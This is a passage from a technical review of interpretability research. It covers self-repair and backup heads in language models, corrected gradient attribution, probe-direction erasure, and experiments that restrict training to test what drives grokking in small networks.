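If removing a head barely reduces performance, the head may contribute nothing, or the network may have had more accuracy than it needed, as in the example with three heads. Other components may also change their output within the same forward pass and make up for the missing head, which is called self-repair. An ablation score alone can't distinguish these cases.

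Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Their method relies on the transformer's residual stream, a running total to which every head and MLP layer adds its output. At the end, the model normalises this total and converts it into a score for each possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the correct token.

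Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5. If nothing else changes when a researcher removes it, the correct token's score should fall by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is the amount of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For most of the models, they did this over a million tokens of ordinary training text. They looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. In early layers they often found what they call breakage, where later components performed worse after the removal. Self-repair is therefore a less obvious explanation for Ye's results, because Ye's overrated components were in early layers. However, Ye's networks were far smaller and learned very different tasks.

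The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for one head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher score without the head than with it. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the change in score after its removal. The average change in score can therefore be near zero even when removing a head lowers the score on many tokens and raises it on others.

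Final normalisation is one source of self-repair, and it works even if no other component changes its output. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing the head usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token.

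For example, suppose the stream consists of two numbers and only the first affects the correct token's score. Two heads each add 1 to the first number, and another part of the network sets the second number to 1. The stream is (2, 1), its length is 2.24, and the score is 2 ÷ 2.24 = 0.89. Removing one head leaves (1, 1), which has a length of 1.41, so the score falls by 0.19 to 1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71. If the divisor had stayed at 2.24, the score would have fallen by 0.45. The change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though the other head's output did not change.

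Rushing and Nanda derive a general formula for a head with no other components after it:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S is the divisor before the removal and S′ is the divisor afterwards. A small change in the divisor can matter because it rescales the whole score. If the old score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

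In Pythia-160M, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one such head and checked the tokens on which it had the largest direct effect. The normalisation's divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when the replacement was the head's output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. Setting another last-layer head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had been supporting that token. They therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the divisor fixed during the test.

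Across models, normalisation compensated for roughly 30% of the direct effect lost when a head was removed. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because the percentage can be extreme when the direct effect is small and they had to cap each one between 0% and 100%. This repair is a side effect of how normalisation is calculated, so it doesn't show that the network has learned a second way to do the task.

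Some neurons in later MLP layers partly cancel what earlier heads add, an effect called erasure. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This small ablation effect is arguably correct, since 0.3 is the head's net contribution. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that it is unclear whether the direct effect or the net effect is the head's true effect.

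A few neurons often did much of this repair, but which ones depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

**Backup heads.** In other cases, a different head takes over the removed head's function. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. Researchers measure success by the margin, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

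Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three name movers lowers the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads then roughly triple their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing these backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. This is stronger evidence of compensation than Ye's joint removal, because the margin is continuous and reveals small losses that accuracy hides.

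Rushing and Nanda speculate about why models have backups they were not trained to have. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first one to do it may also mark it as done. If a researcher removes that head, the task is not marked as done, so a later head does it. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as one possible explanation of some self-repair.

### How self-repair misleads gradients

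Self-repair also affects gradients, even though computing a gradient doesn't require removing anything, because it acts on small changes too. In the example with the stream (2, 1), slightly raising one head's output increases the score at a rate of 0.09 per unit. If the divisor stayed fixed, the rate would be 0.45. The ordinary gradient is five times smaller because a larger output also lengthens the stream, so the model divides by a larger number.

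Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found a similar effect inside attention heads. A head gives each earlier token a raw attention score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the information, or values, at those tokens. Because the weights add up to 1, increasing one decreases the others.

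Suppose a head places weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 0.98. If a researcher removes the first token's score, most of its weight moves to the second token and the output falls only to 0.96. Removing both scores reduces the output to 0. Either token can supply the information, so removing one at a time makes each look unimportant.

The gradient gives the same impression. For token j, the gradient with respect to the raw score is

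weight of j × Σ (weight of k × (g_j − g_k))

where the sum runs over the other tokens k, and g is the rate at which the model's output changes with each token's weight. In the example, g is 1, 1 and 0 for the three tokens. The first two tokens cancel each other because their values of g are equal, and only the third token, with its tiny weight, contributes to the sum. The gradient for the first score is about 0.01, although the gradient for the first weight is 1.

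Edin and colleagues found instances of this pattern in every input they tested. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets, though these counts depend on their thresholds for treating a weight as important and information as similar. The gradients they computed describe how a trained model responds to one input. Redundancy between tokens can also shrink the gradient that trains a head's query and key weights, because that gradient passes back through the same softmax.

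Whether a gradient overstates or understates a redundant component's importance depends on how the network combines that component with the others. In the network that adds two weights, both receive the full gradient because neither reduces the other's effect on the sum. In softmax attention, the two tokens draw on the same fixed amount of weight, and their gradients nearly cancel. This difference could explain both the overrated early components that Ye describes and the underrated attention scores that Edin and colleagues describe, though neither study tested a shared explanation.

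To correct the gradient, Edin and colleagues changed three steps in its calculation while leaving the model itself unchanged:

- They treat the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant. In the example with the stream (2, 1), this raises the gradient from 0.09 to 0.45.
- They recompute the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which makes the weights more even. More tokens then take part in the sum, including some with different information, so the gradient no longer cancels so completely.
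- They halve the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces 12 and 15, their product is 180. The ordinary gradient predicts that setting the input to zero will lower the product by 360, because it counts the full effect through each factor.

On a benchmark that tests how well a method finds the parts of a model responsible for a task, the corrected gradient scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results for all the models and tasks, and 0.27 for choosing parts at random. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores whether a part helps or hurts, the corrected gradient did about as well as that earlier method.

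The normalisation step helped a lot in some models but not in all. In a related test, Edin and colleagues removed the words that the method ranked as most important and measured how much the model's prediction worsened. Leaving out the normalisation step reduced this effect from 0.69 to 0.36 for one small Llama model answering yes-or-no questions, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.67 for a Qwen model on the same questions.

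Edin and colleagues also point out that their method estimates the effect of changing all the interacting attention scores together, while a real change to the model might affect only one of them. The benchmark used models that had finished training, so it doesn't show whether a corrected gradient would give earlier or more reliable warnings during training.

### Searching for the heads that take over

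Correcting a gradient can't reveal a backup that is completely inactive. Suppose a main head outputs 1, and a backup head outputs the amount by which the main head falls short of 0.5, or zero if there is no shortfall. While the main head works, the backup outputs zero, and removing it changes nothing. Its gradient is also zero, because a slight change in the main head doesn't activate it. A head that never does anything would give the same results. The difference appears only when a researcher removes the main head and the backup starts to output 0.5.

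Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based only on these quantities can distinguish them.

In conditional co-ablation, a researcher first chooses a main set of heads, such as the three name movers. The researcher then measures how much removing a candidate head changes the model's output probabilities, once with the main set present and once with it absent. The candidate's score is the second change minus the first. The backup in the example scores highly because removing it matters only when the main set is absent, whereas a head that is equally important in both cases scores zero.

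Gong and colleagues tested whether this score could pick out the eight known backups from the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above one of the other heads, also chosen at random, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measurement | Chance that a backup outranks another head |
|---|---|
| Ablation of single heads in the intact model | 0.603 |
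| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation damage after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Gradient-based score after removing the name movers | 0.767 |
| Change in a gradient-based score between the two conditions | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues compared a gradient-based score between the intact model and the model with its main heads removed, and this comparison did almost as well as conditional co-ablation. Gradients can therefore help to find backups if researchers also measure them with the main heads removed. Measuring only the intact model hurt the results more than using gradients did.

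Any severe damage to a model might activate some heads, so they also removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage at a similar depth. Across 16 such sets, the probability averaged only 0.40, so the response was specific to the name movers. They then repeated the original test with the normalisation divisors held at their values from the intact model. The probability rose to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Normalisation therefore adds to the apparent repair but doesn't explain the backup heads.

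To test whether the backups' response preserves the behaviour, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. This keeps whatever the backups normally contribute and blocks only their response to the removal. Unlike freezing weights during training, it holds only the heads' outputs constant, in a model that is already trained.

Blocking the response of the eight known backups lowered the margin by 0.57. Blocking the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, so the method seems to have found heads outside the known list that also help. Blocking eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37. Removing the name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28 when all the other heads could respond.

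They also checked whether the heads they found improve an explanation of how the model does the task. Removing the name movers should affect a good explanation the same way it affects the full model. For an explanation based on the main circuit alone, the mismatch in the margin was 0.47. Adding the eight top-ranked heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Adding heads chosen only for the damage their removal causes once the name movers are gone reduced it further, to 0.18. But the effect of removing those heads was less similar to the effect of removing the known backups than it was for the top-ranked heads, so a small mismatch is not enough to identify a backup.

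The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. For four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared the method's ranking with the amount of repair they measured directly. The average rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, adding the induction heads that the method chose improved the explanation more than adding random heads did, but improved it more than adding each model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

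The method also requires a researcher to know which heads to remove first. If an unknown head can replace a component, removing that component alone will not reveal this. A null ablation result therefore shows only that the behaviour survives without the component when the other components can still compensate. The component's gradient may predict a behaviour that survives the loss of that component alone but not the loss of its substitutes as well.

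### Removing a direction without removing the information

Ablation can also fail because it leaves the relevant information in place. Researchers often train a probe to read some property from a layer's activations and find the direction that the probe uses. They then remove this direction from the activations as the model runs. The model seems not to need the property if it still does its task, and seems to depend on the property if its performance drops sharply.

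Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows. Suppose, for example, that a layer stores the answer to a yes-or-no question in each of two numbers, and the probe reads only the first. Removing the first number disables the probe, but a new probe can read the answer from the second. If the model also reads the first number, its performance collapses even though the layer still contains the answer. If the model reads the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it depends on the answer.

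Jiang tested this on three tasks: tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and tracking the depth of nested brackets. The networks were small transformers and four kinds of recurrent or similar models, with four seeds for each combination of task and model. After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

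In a more thorough test, the researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no new probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes the subspace spanned by all the removed directions from the running model. Deleting many directions can damage the model whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the result with deleting random subspaces of the same size.

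On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the subspace reduced their accuracy above chance by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by at most 3.9%. The networks had also depended on the information in the first test, but removing a single direction had barely disturbed it.

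The bracket task shows the opposite mistake. Removing the probe's single direction reduced the transformer's performance by close to a third, yet a new probe read the depth as well as before. This drop showed that the model was sensitive to that direction, but not whether it could have done the task without information about depth. The subspace test was also harder to interpret here, because it reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer with only 128. Removing 100 random directions reduced performance by 59%. The contrast was much clearer with 32 directions, where performance fell by 83% for the probes' directions and 4% for random ones.

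The information did seem unnecessary in one network, a Mamba model, which is an alternative to the transformer that updates a running summary of its input. On the odd-or-even task, Jiang removed 23 directions, after which a new probe reached 51.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The model performed as well as before. This was the only case among the small networks in which complete erasure did not hurt performance, and it is much stronger evidence that the information is unnecessary than a null result from removing a single direction.

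This evidence is still not conclusive, because the probes were linear. They could detect a property only as a weighted sum of activations, so they could miss information the model kept in a nonlinear form. Jiang also tested larger pretrained models on the odd-or-even task, where deleting 256 directions reduced performance by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M. Deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%. But probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases in these larger models, so most of the erasures were incomplete.

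The layer where a property is easiest to read can also differ from the layer where disturbing it does the most harm. On the bracket task, a probe in Pythia-160M was most accurate (98.8%) in the last layer. Removing the probe's direction did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by about 30 points, although this varied a lot between seeds. In Mamba-130M, the probe was also most accurate in the last layer, but removing its direction there lowered performance by less than 1 point. The same intervention four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points. A monitor placed where a signal is clearest may therefore be in a different part of the network from the one most vulnerable to intervention.

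The same caution applies when a researcher selects a direction because its gradient rose before a behaviour appeared. If the behaviour survives after the researcher removes that direction, the network may still have the same information in many other directions.

### Brief silencing and permanent damage in brains

Neuroscientists have found both kinds of misleading result. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in a premotor area predicts which movement it will make. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found that this activity withstands large-scale silencing of the area in one hemisphere. It did not recover in time when they silenced both hemispheres, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence that either side can restore the other. The area as a whole is necessary for planning and starting licks to one side,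 according to *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning*, so the harmless one-sided silencing did not mean that the activity was irrelevant. The zebra finches whose song broke down under sudden silencing are an example of the reverse problem. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that birds sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days after permanently losing the region, without practice in between. Activity in the downstream area that controls the song's timing also recovered within days. The same team found that silencing the motor cortex of rats with a drug disrupted a learned lever-pressing skill, but destroying it after training left the skill intact, even though rats need the motor cortex to learn the skill.

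## Evidence from freezing and restricting training in small networks

A part of a neural network may be needed for learning a skill but not for performing it, like the rats' motor cortex. To test this, researchers have to intervene while the network is still learning. Many of these experiments use grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new examples correctly only much later, often abruptly. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

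The usual task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 97, the count returns to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 is 13. A small transformer trains on half of the 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums. In one common set-up, it has memorised these by about step 500 but doesn't reach 90% accuracy on the other half until about step 2,900.

Because the jump is late and abrupt, researchers can easily compare its timing with that of a signal. The networks are also small enough to train repeatedly from the same starting weights, with a different restriction each time. Some runs never grok, so researchers can check for false alarms. In the set-up above, for example, networks fail to generalise without weight decay, and even with it they never learn certain harder formulas, such as a² + ab + b².

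### The directions in which weights move

Training usually moves a network's weights much further in some directions than in others. Spectral-edge analysis looks for these dominant directions, and *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) describes the method in detail. A researcher records how the weights changed over a recent stretch of training, then applies singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the most movement, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on, and gives each direction a strength. If two weights changed by (3, 1), then (6, 2), then (−3, −1), a single direction would account for all the movement. The spectral edge is the place in the list where the strengths drop most sharply, which separates a few dominant directions from the rest.

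Xu reports that changes in this gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay and appeared in only one of 24 runs without it. This apparently low false-alarm rate may be misleading, because weight decay directly changes the weight updates and these networks also need it to grok. The gap may therefore change under weight decay whether or not grokking follows. Runs with weight decay that never grok would be a better control.

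*Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) then studied whether the dominant directions matter for what a network learns. Xu analysed the 131,072 attention weights of two-layer transformers that learned four operations modulo 97. At each checkpoint, Xu found the three dominant directions of the 20 most recent weight changes and nudged the attention weights along each one. Xu measured how much this changed the network's sensitivity to its inputs, meaning the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the input embeddings, and divided the result by the typical result for random directions.

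For addition, this ratio peaked at about 9 before grokking and fell afterwards. For the other three operations, it peaked between 3 and 4. When Xu applied the same procedure to gradients instead of weight changes, the average peaks were between 121 and 220.

Much of this increase follows from how the measure is built. The gradient and the sensitivity both depend on the same derivatives of the network, so a step along the gradient necessarily changes the sensitivity a lot. The latest gradient alone gave a ratio of 648, which Xu describes as close to a tautology. The ratio for gradients also stays high after grokking, so it is more useful for identifying influential directions than for determining when the transition happens.

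In a network that learned all four operations at once, the directions of the weight changes had ratios of only 0.1 to 0.9, which is worse than random, even though the network grokked every operation. The directions of each operation's own gradient had ratios of 20 to 45. The optimizer adds the four gradients, which partly cancels them, and then mixes in momentum and weight decay. A monitor that recorded only weight changes could therefore miss directions that are clear in a single task's gradient.

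### Removing the dominant directions

If a network needed the three dominant directions to generalise, removing them should delay or prevent grokking. Xu removed them from attention at every training step, while the rest of the network trained as usual. In another condition, attention could move only in those three directions. Xu also ran both conditions with three random directions, redrawn at each step.

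Xu carried out these interventions in two ways, by altering the gradient before it reached AdamW (Adam combined with weight decay) and by altering the finished update. The table shows the average step at which the networks reached 98% test accuracy on addition, with three seeds per condition.

| Change to attention | Altering the update | Altering the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,342 | 3,358 |
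| Remove the three dominant directions | 2,758 | 3,300 |
| Remove three random directions | 3,417 | 3,358 |
| Keep only the three dominant directions | 1,683 | 1,525 |
| Keep only three random directions | 1,467 | 1,425 |

Grokking occurred in every condition. Removing the dominant directions from the updates seemed to make it 1.21 times as fast. On multiplication, it was 1.09 times as fast, and one of the three seeds became slower. When Xu altered the gradients instead, on addition, the speed-up nearly vanished, so Xu attributes it to the way altering the updates interacts with AdamW.

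Removing a direction from the gradient and removing it from Adam's update give different results because Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 9.9 and 2, and a researcher wants to remove the direction (10, 1). Leaving aside the minus sign in the update rule, Adam would move both weights by about the same amount, say (1, 1). Removing the direction from this update leaves (−0.09, 0.89). Removing it from the gradient leaves (−0.1, 1), which Adam turns into roughly (−1, 1), so the first weight moves about eleven times as far as it does with the altered update. Adam's running averages also differ, because they still include the full gradient when the researcher alters only the update.

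Xu regards altering the gradient as the cleaner test, but the weights can still move in the direction the researcher removed. In the example, the step (−1, 1) is not at right angles to (10, 1), so it moves the weights along that direction. Weight decay can do the same. The right-hand column therefore shows that attention doesn't need the gradient in the dominant directions, but not that its weights never move along them. Altering the update blocks that movement at each step, and the networks still grokked. Together, the two versions are good evidence that, in these networks, the dominant directions are a surface-level signal for acquisition.

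However, the random control for removal is weak. Three random directions out of 131,072 contain only about 0.5% of a gradient's length, so removing them changes almost nothing. If removing the dominant directions had delayed grokking, this control couldn't have shown whether the delay came from which directions were removed or from how much of the gradient was removed.

Restricting training of the attention weights to three directions more than doubled the speed of grokking, and random directions worked at least as well as dominant ones. Xu concludes that the number of directions mattered but not which ones were used, and that most of the movement in the attention weights did not contribute to grokking, at least with these training settings.

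A simpler explanation may be that the network grokked with very little learning in attention. When Xu restricted the updates to three random directions, attention's steps kept about 0.5% of their length, so attention stayed almost frozen at its random starting weights. Freezing attention completely would test this explanation, but it was not one of the five conditions. The explanation is plausible for this task because Truong, Doan and colleagues found in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) that networks without any attention can also grok modular addition.

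Attention's movement may still have contributed to the ordinary runs, as the weight *a* does in the two-weight network, even though the embeddings and MLP layers can work without it. The speed-up suggests that training attention fully also slowed the transition, and Xu leaves the reason open. The restriction didn't replace weight decay. In a test with one seed and no weight decay, neither the ordinary run nor the two restricted ones grokked within 8,000 steps.

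### A warning from the curvature of the loss

Other restrictions do prevent grokking. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, started from a signal that measures how one training step changes the gradient for the next. Suppose a network takes a step on a batch of examples, A, and then a step on another batch, B. If the slope of the loss is the same everywhere, reversing the order makes no difference. If the loss is curved, the two orders lead to different weights. The commutator defect measures how different they are:

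defect = distance between the two end points ÷ (length of step A × length of step B)

Both step lengths are measured from the starting weights. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, which starts at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A has the gradient *w*, and batch B has the gradient 3(*w* − 2). Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.9 and then 1.23. Training on B and then A takes it to 1.3 and then 1.17. The end points are 0.06 apart and the steps are 0.1 and 0.3 long, so the defect is 0.06 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 2.

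Xu counted a warning when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In 12 runs that grokked, covering four operations with three seeds each, the warning came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with an average of 1,117.

The defect also grew when the networks failed to generalise. It reached 30 to 50 times its early value on two operations that they never learned, and at least 513 times in the runs that grokked. The two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards, but their early curves overlap, so a researcher can't tell from the start of a rise whether grokking will follow.

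Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested the same signal on two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network tracks the depth of nested brackets after training on only 50 sequences. On SCAN, the warning came before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked and did not come in the twelfth.

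The Dyck runs show that the warning can be a poor predictor of when a run will grok. At one learning rate, it came at step 200 in all three runs, but they grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. At a slower learning rate, the warning came at step 1,000 in one run, which grokked at step 44,000, and at step 13,500 in another, which grokked earlier, at step 29,000.

Xu emphasises that the lead time takes up a larger share of training at slow learning rates. In the slowest SCAN run it reached 97%, so the warning came in the first 3% of training. That leaves plenty of time to respond, but an observer would still need other information to predict when the network will generalise.

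### Suppressing gradients and adding curvature

The curvature that the defect detects lies almost entirely outside the main directions in which the attention weights move. To test whether grokking depends on the gradient outside those directions, Xu first trained a network normally and recorded the main directions for each attention matrix, 16 in total. Xu then repeated the training and, from step 500, split each gradient into g∥, the part along these 16 directions, and g⊥, everything else. The optimizer received

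new gradient = g∥ + (1 − s) × g⊥

where s sets the strength of the suppression. With s = 0 the gradient is unchanged, with s = 0.75 the second part shrinks to a quarter, and with s = 1 it disappears.

With s = 1, none of the 12 runs grokked. With s = 0.75, they grokked 600 to 800 steps late, a delay of 20–25%. Xu concludes that grokking requires the gradient outside the 16 directions. In a control experiment with 16 random directions, intermediate strengths changed the timing by less than 50 steps. Full strength also prevented grokking in the control, so the complete failure is not specific to the directions Xu chose.

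At full strength (s = 1), the intervention also restricts much more than attention. The 16 directions lie entirely within the attention weights, but the formula applies to the whole network, so the embeddings, MLP layers and output layer receive no gradient and change only through weight decay. This would probably prevent grokking regardless of the role curvature plays. It also explains why keeping 16 directions could prevent grokking in this study, while keeping only three sped it up in the removal study, which restricted only attention and let everything else train.

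The results at intermediate strengths are more informative, although the random control is weak here too. Sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so the formula multiplies nearly all of it by the same number, 1 − s. AdamW largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so we would expect this control to have little effect. With the 16 attention directions, AdamW also cancels the change outside attention, but within attention the gradient points more strongly towards the chosen directions. The delay therefore suggests that the direction in which attention moves can affect the timing, but doesn't show that the curvature itself causes grokking.

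It is still unclear why emphasising certain directions in attention slowed grokking here but sped it up in the removal study. One study fixed the directions in advance and the other updated them during training, which may explain the difference, but neither tested this.

Xu also tried to bring grokking forward by repeatedly pushing the weights in the direction in which the two orders of training differed. These pushes were 50 to 500 times as long as an ordinary gradient step. All 27 runs grokked at around step 3,200, about when they did without the pushes, and random pushes of the same length had no effect either. So adding curvature in this way was not enough to cause grokking in modular arithmetic.

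The other tasks gave different results. On Dyck, Xu found that one push in this direction brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a similar push stopped the network from grokking within the training budget. Repeatedly adding small amounts of noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in the ordinary runs. The paper describes this as roughly 32% faster than the fastest ordinary run, but these figures give only about 11%.

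Suppressing the gradient outside the main directions delayed grokking on Dyck and SCAN but did not prevent it. Grokking came at about step 4,500 instead of 2,900 on Dyck, and at about step 28,500 on SCAN. Penalising this part of the gradient, without removing it, delayed grokking on Dyck and prevented it on SCAN within the training budget. Xu describes the suppressed part as necessary on all three tasks, which is true only if "necessary" includes cases where the network learns the same behaviour later.

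### Fixing the size of the weights

The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) can also predict grokking. It usually rises while a network memorises its training data and then falls under weight decay, and the network generalises during the fall. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned this pattern into a forecast:

steps from memorisation to grokking ≈ log(V_mem ÷ V*) ÷ (2κηλ)

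V_mem is the squared norm at memorisation, and V* is the squared norm at which the network usually generalises. The learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ are as before, and κ corrects for using AdamW. At the study's main settings, V_mem is about 11,900, V* is 2,500, κ is about 0.25, η is 0.001 and λ is 1, so the formula gives about 3,100 steps. After calibration on these settings, the formula's forecasts for 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decay coefficients were wrong by 17.7% on average.

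Truong and colleagues tested whether the fall in the norm causes grokking by intervening in training, with three seeds per condition. All three ordinary runs grokked, but no run did when the team either froze the norm or switched off weight decay at memorisation.

Shrinking every weight by 10% a single time had little effect. The median change in the delay was 80 extra steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 fewer to 419 more. Shrinking the weights at memorisation would reduce the squared norm by 19%, which should save about 420 steps according to the formula. Three pairs of runs are too few to rule out a modest speed-up, but the result gives no sign that reducing the norm is enough by itself.

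Truong and colleagues argue that the weights must also change direction. Between memorisation and grokking, the weights of the ordinary networks, treated as a single vector, turned by about 47°. They turned by only 10–13° in the runs with a frozen norm or no weight decay. Shrinking all the weights equally does not change their direction, which may explain why it did not speed up grokking. Freezing the norm kept the weights large, but they also turned much less, so those runs do not isolate the effect of weight size.

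A larger study in June 2026 raises the possibility that freezing the norm only delayed grokking. Truong and colleagues used a small network without attention to learn addition modulo 59. After memorisation, they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the value at which the network usually groks. They ran 16 seeds per condition, with these results at the standard learning rate:

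| Norm relative to its usual value at grokking | Median step at which the network grokked |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks could therefore grok at any of these norms. In a finer test between 0.85 and 1.25, each increase of 0.1 roughly doubled the time needed to grok. At 1.30, no network grokked within 20,000 steps, and the team had previously interpreted this to mean that the norm prevented grokking. When they extended training to 30,000 steps, most networks grokked, and in another test with a limit of 160,000 steps, all 12 did.

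The May study's runs with a frozen norm may have failed for the same reason. Their norm was about 109 at memorisation, more than twice the value at which those networks usually grokked. The June study tested norms only up to 1.30 times the usual value, and used a different network, so we can't infer from its results how long the May runs would have needed.

Rescaling the norm once had little effect in the June study either. Multiplying it by 0.70 to 1.30 changed the time to grokking by at most about 15% compared with the ordinary run, because the optimizer soon brought the norm back towards its usual value. The norm is therefore a surface-level signal if researchers change it briefly, but a structural signal for the timing of grokking if they hold it at a different value throughout training.

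Large weights also turn through a smaller angle with each step. This slower turning, rather than the norm itself, might cause some of the delay, but one result in the June study suggests that it doesn't cause all of it. At the highest norm, Truong and colleagues raised the learning rate eightfold, which should more than compensate for weights that are 30% larger. The networks still took 16,893 steps, compared with 4,077 at the usual norm and the original learning rate.

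The effect of the norm also depends on the architecture. In an attention network with layer normalisation, which means the size of most weights has little effect on the output, holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed grokking by a factor of at most about two. When the team removed the normalisation layers, the steep delay returned. They do not claim that the norm always controls grokking, and they cite others' experiments in which networks grokked without weight decay or while their norm was growing.

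### A signal in the activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked for a warning in the activations just before the output layer. They measured how evenly the variation between inputs is spread over different directions in these activations. If there are d directions and direction k accounts for a share p_k of the variation, the normalised spectral entropy is

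−Σ p_k log p_k ÷ log d

It is 1 if the variation is spread evenly and 0 if it all lies along one direction. With two directions, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47.

In all ten runs of the main experiment, the entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network grokked, an average of 1,020 steps earlier. Preventing this fall by mixing the network's representations during training delayed grokking by 5,020 steps. When the weights were also rescaled to match the norm in ordinary runs, the delay grew to 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 runs grokked within 50,000 steps.

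The second test makes it unlikely that a change in the norm caused the delay. But mixing representations may interfere with learning in other ways, so the entropy itself may not be the cause. The entropy also fell in MLP networks that never grokked, so this signal can give false positives too.

### What the restrictions allowed the networks to do

These experiments differ in how much of the network could still adapt, which affects what they can show about necessity.

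| Intervention | What could still adapt | Control | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove three dominant directions from attention's gradient | Other directions in attention and all other components | Remove three random directions | 3 | Grokking at about the usual time |
| Keep only 16 fixed directions in the whole network's gradient | Those directions, plus changes from weight decay | Keep 16 random directions | 12 | No grokking, including in the control |
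| Freeze the norm at memorisation | The relative sizes and signs of the weights | Ordinary training | 3 | No grokking within the training budget |
| Hold the norm 30% above its usual value | The relative sizes and signs of the weights | Hold the norm at its usual value | 16 | Grokking about seven times later |

Removing three directions from attention leaves the network many ways to compensate, so if it still groks, that shows only that it can learn without the gradient in those directions. A failure when the entire network is restricted gives little information about any particular component, because the network has almost no way to compensate. The most informative experiments lie between these extremes. They restrict one part or property of the network by varying amounts, compare the result with a control that disturbs training equally, and run long enough to distinguish a delay from a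 permanent failure.

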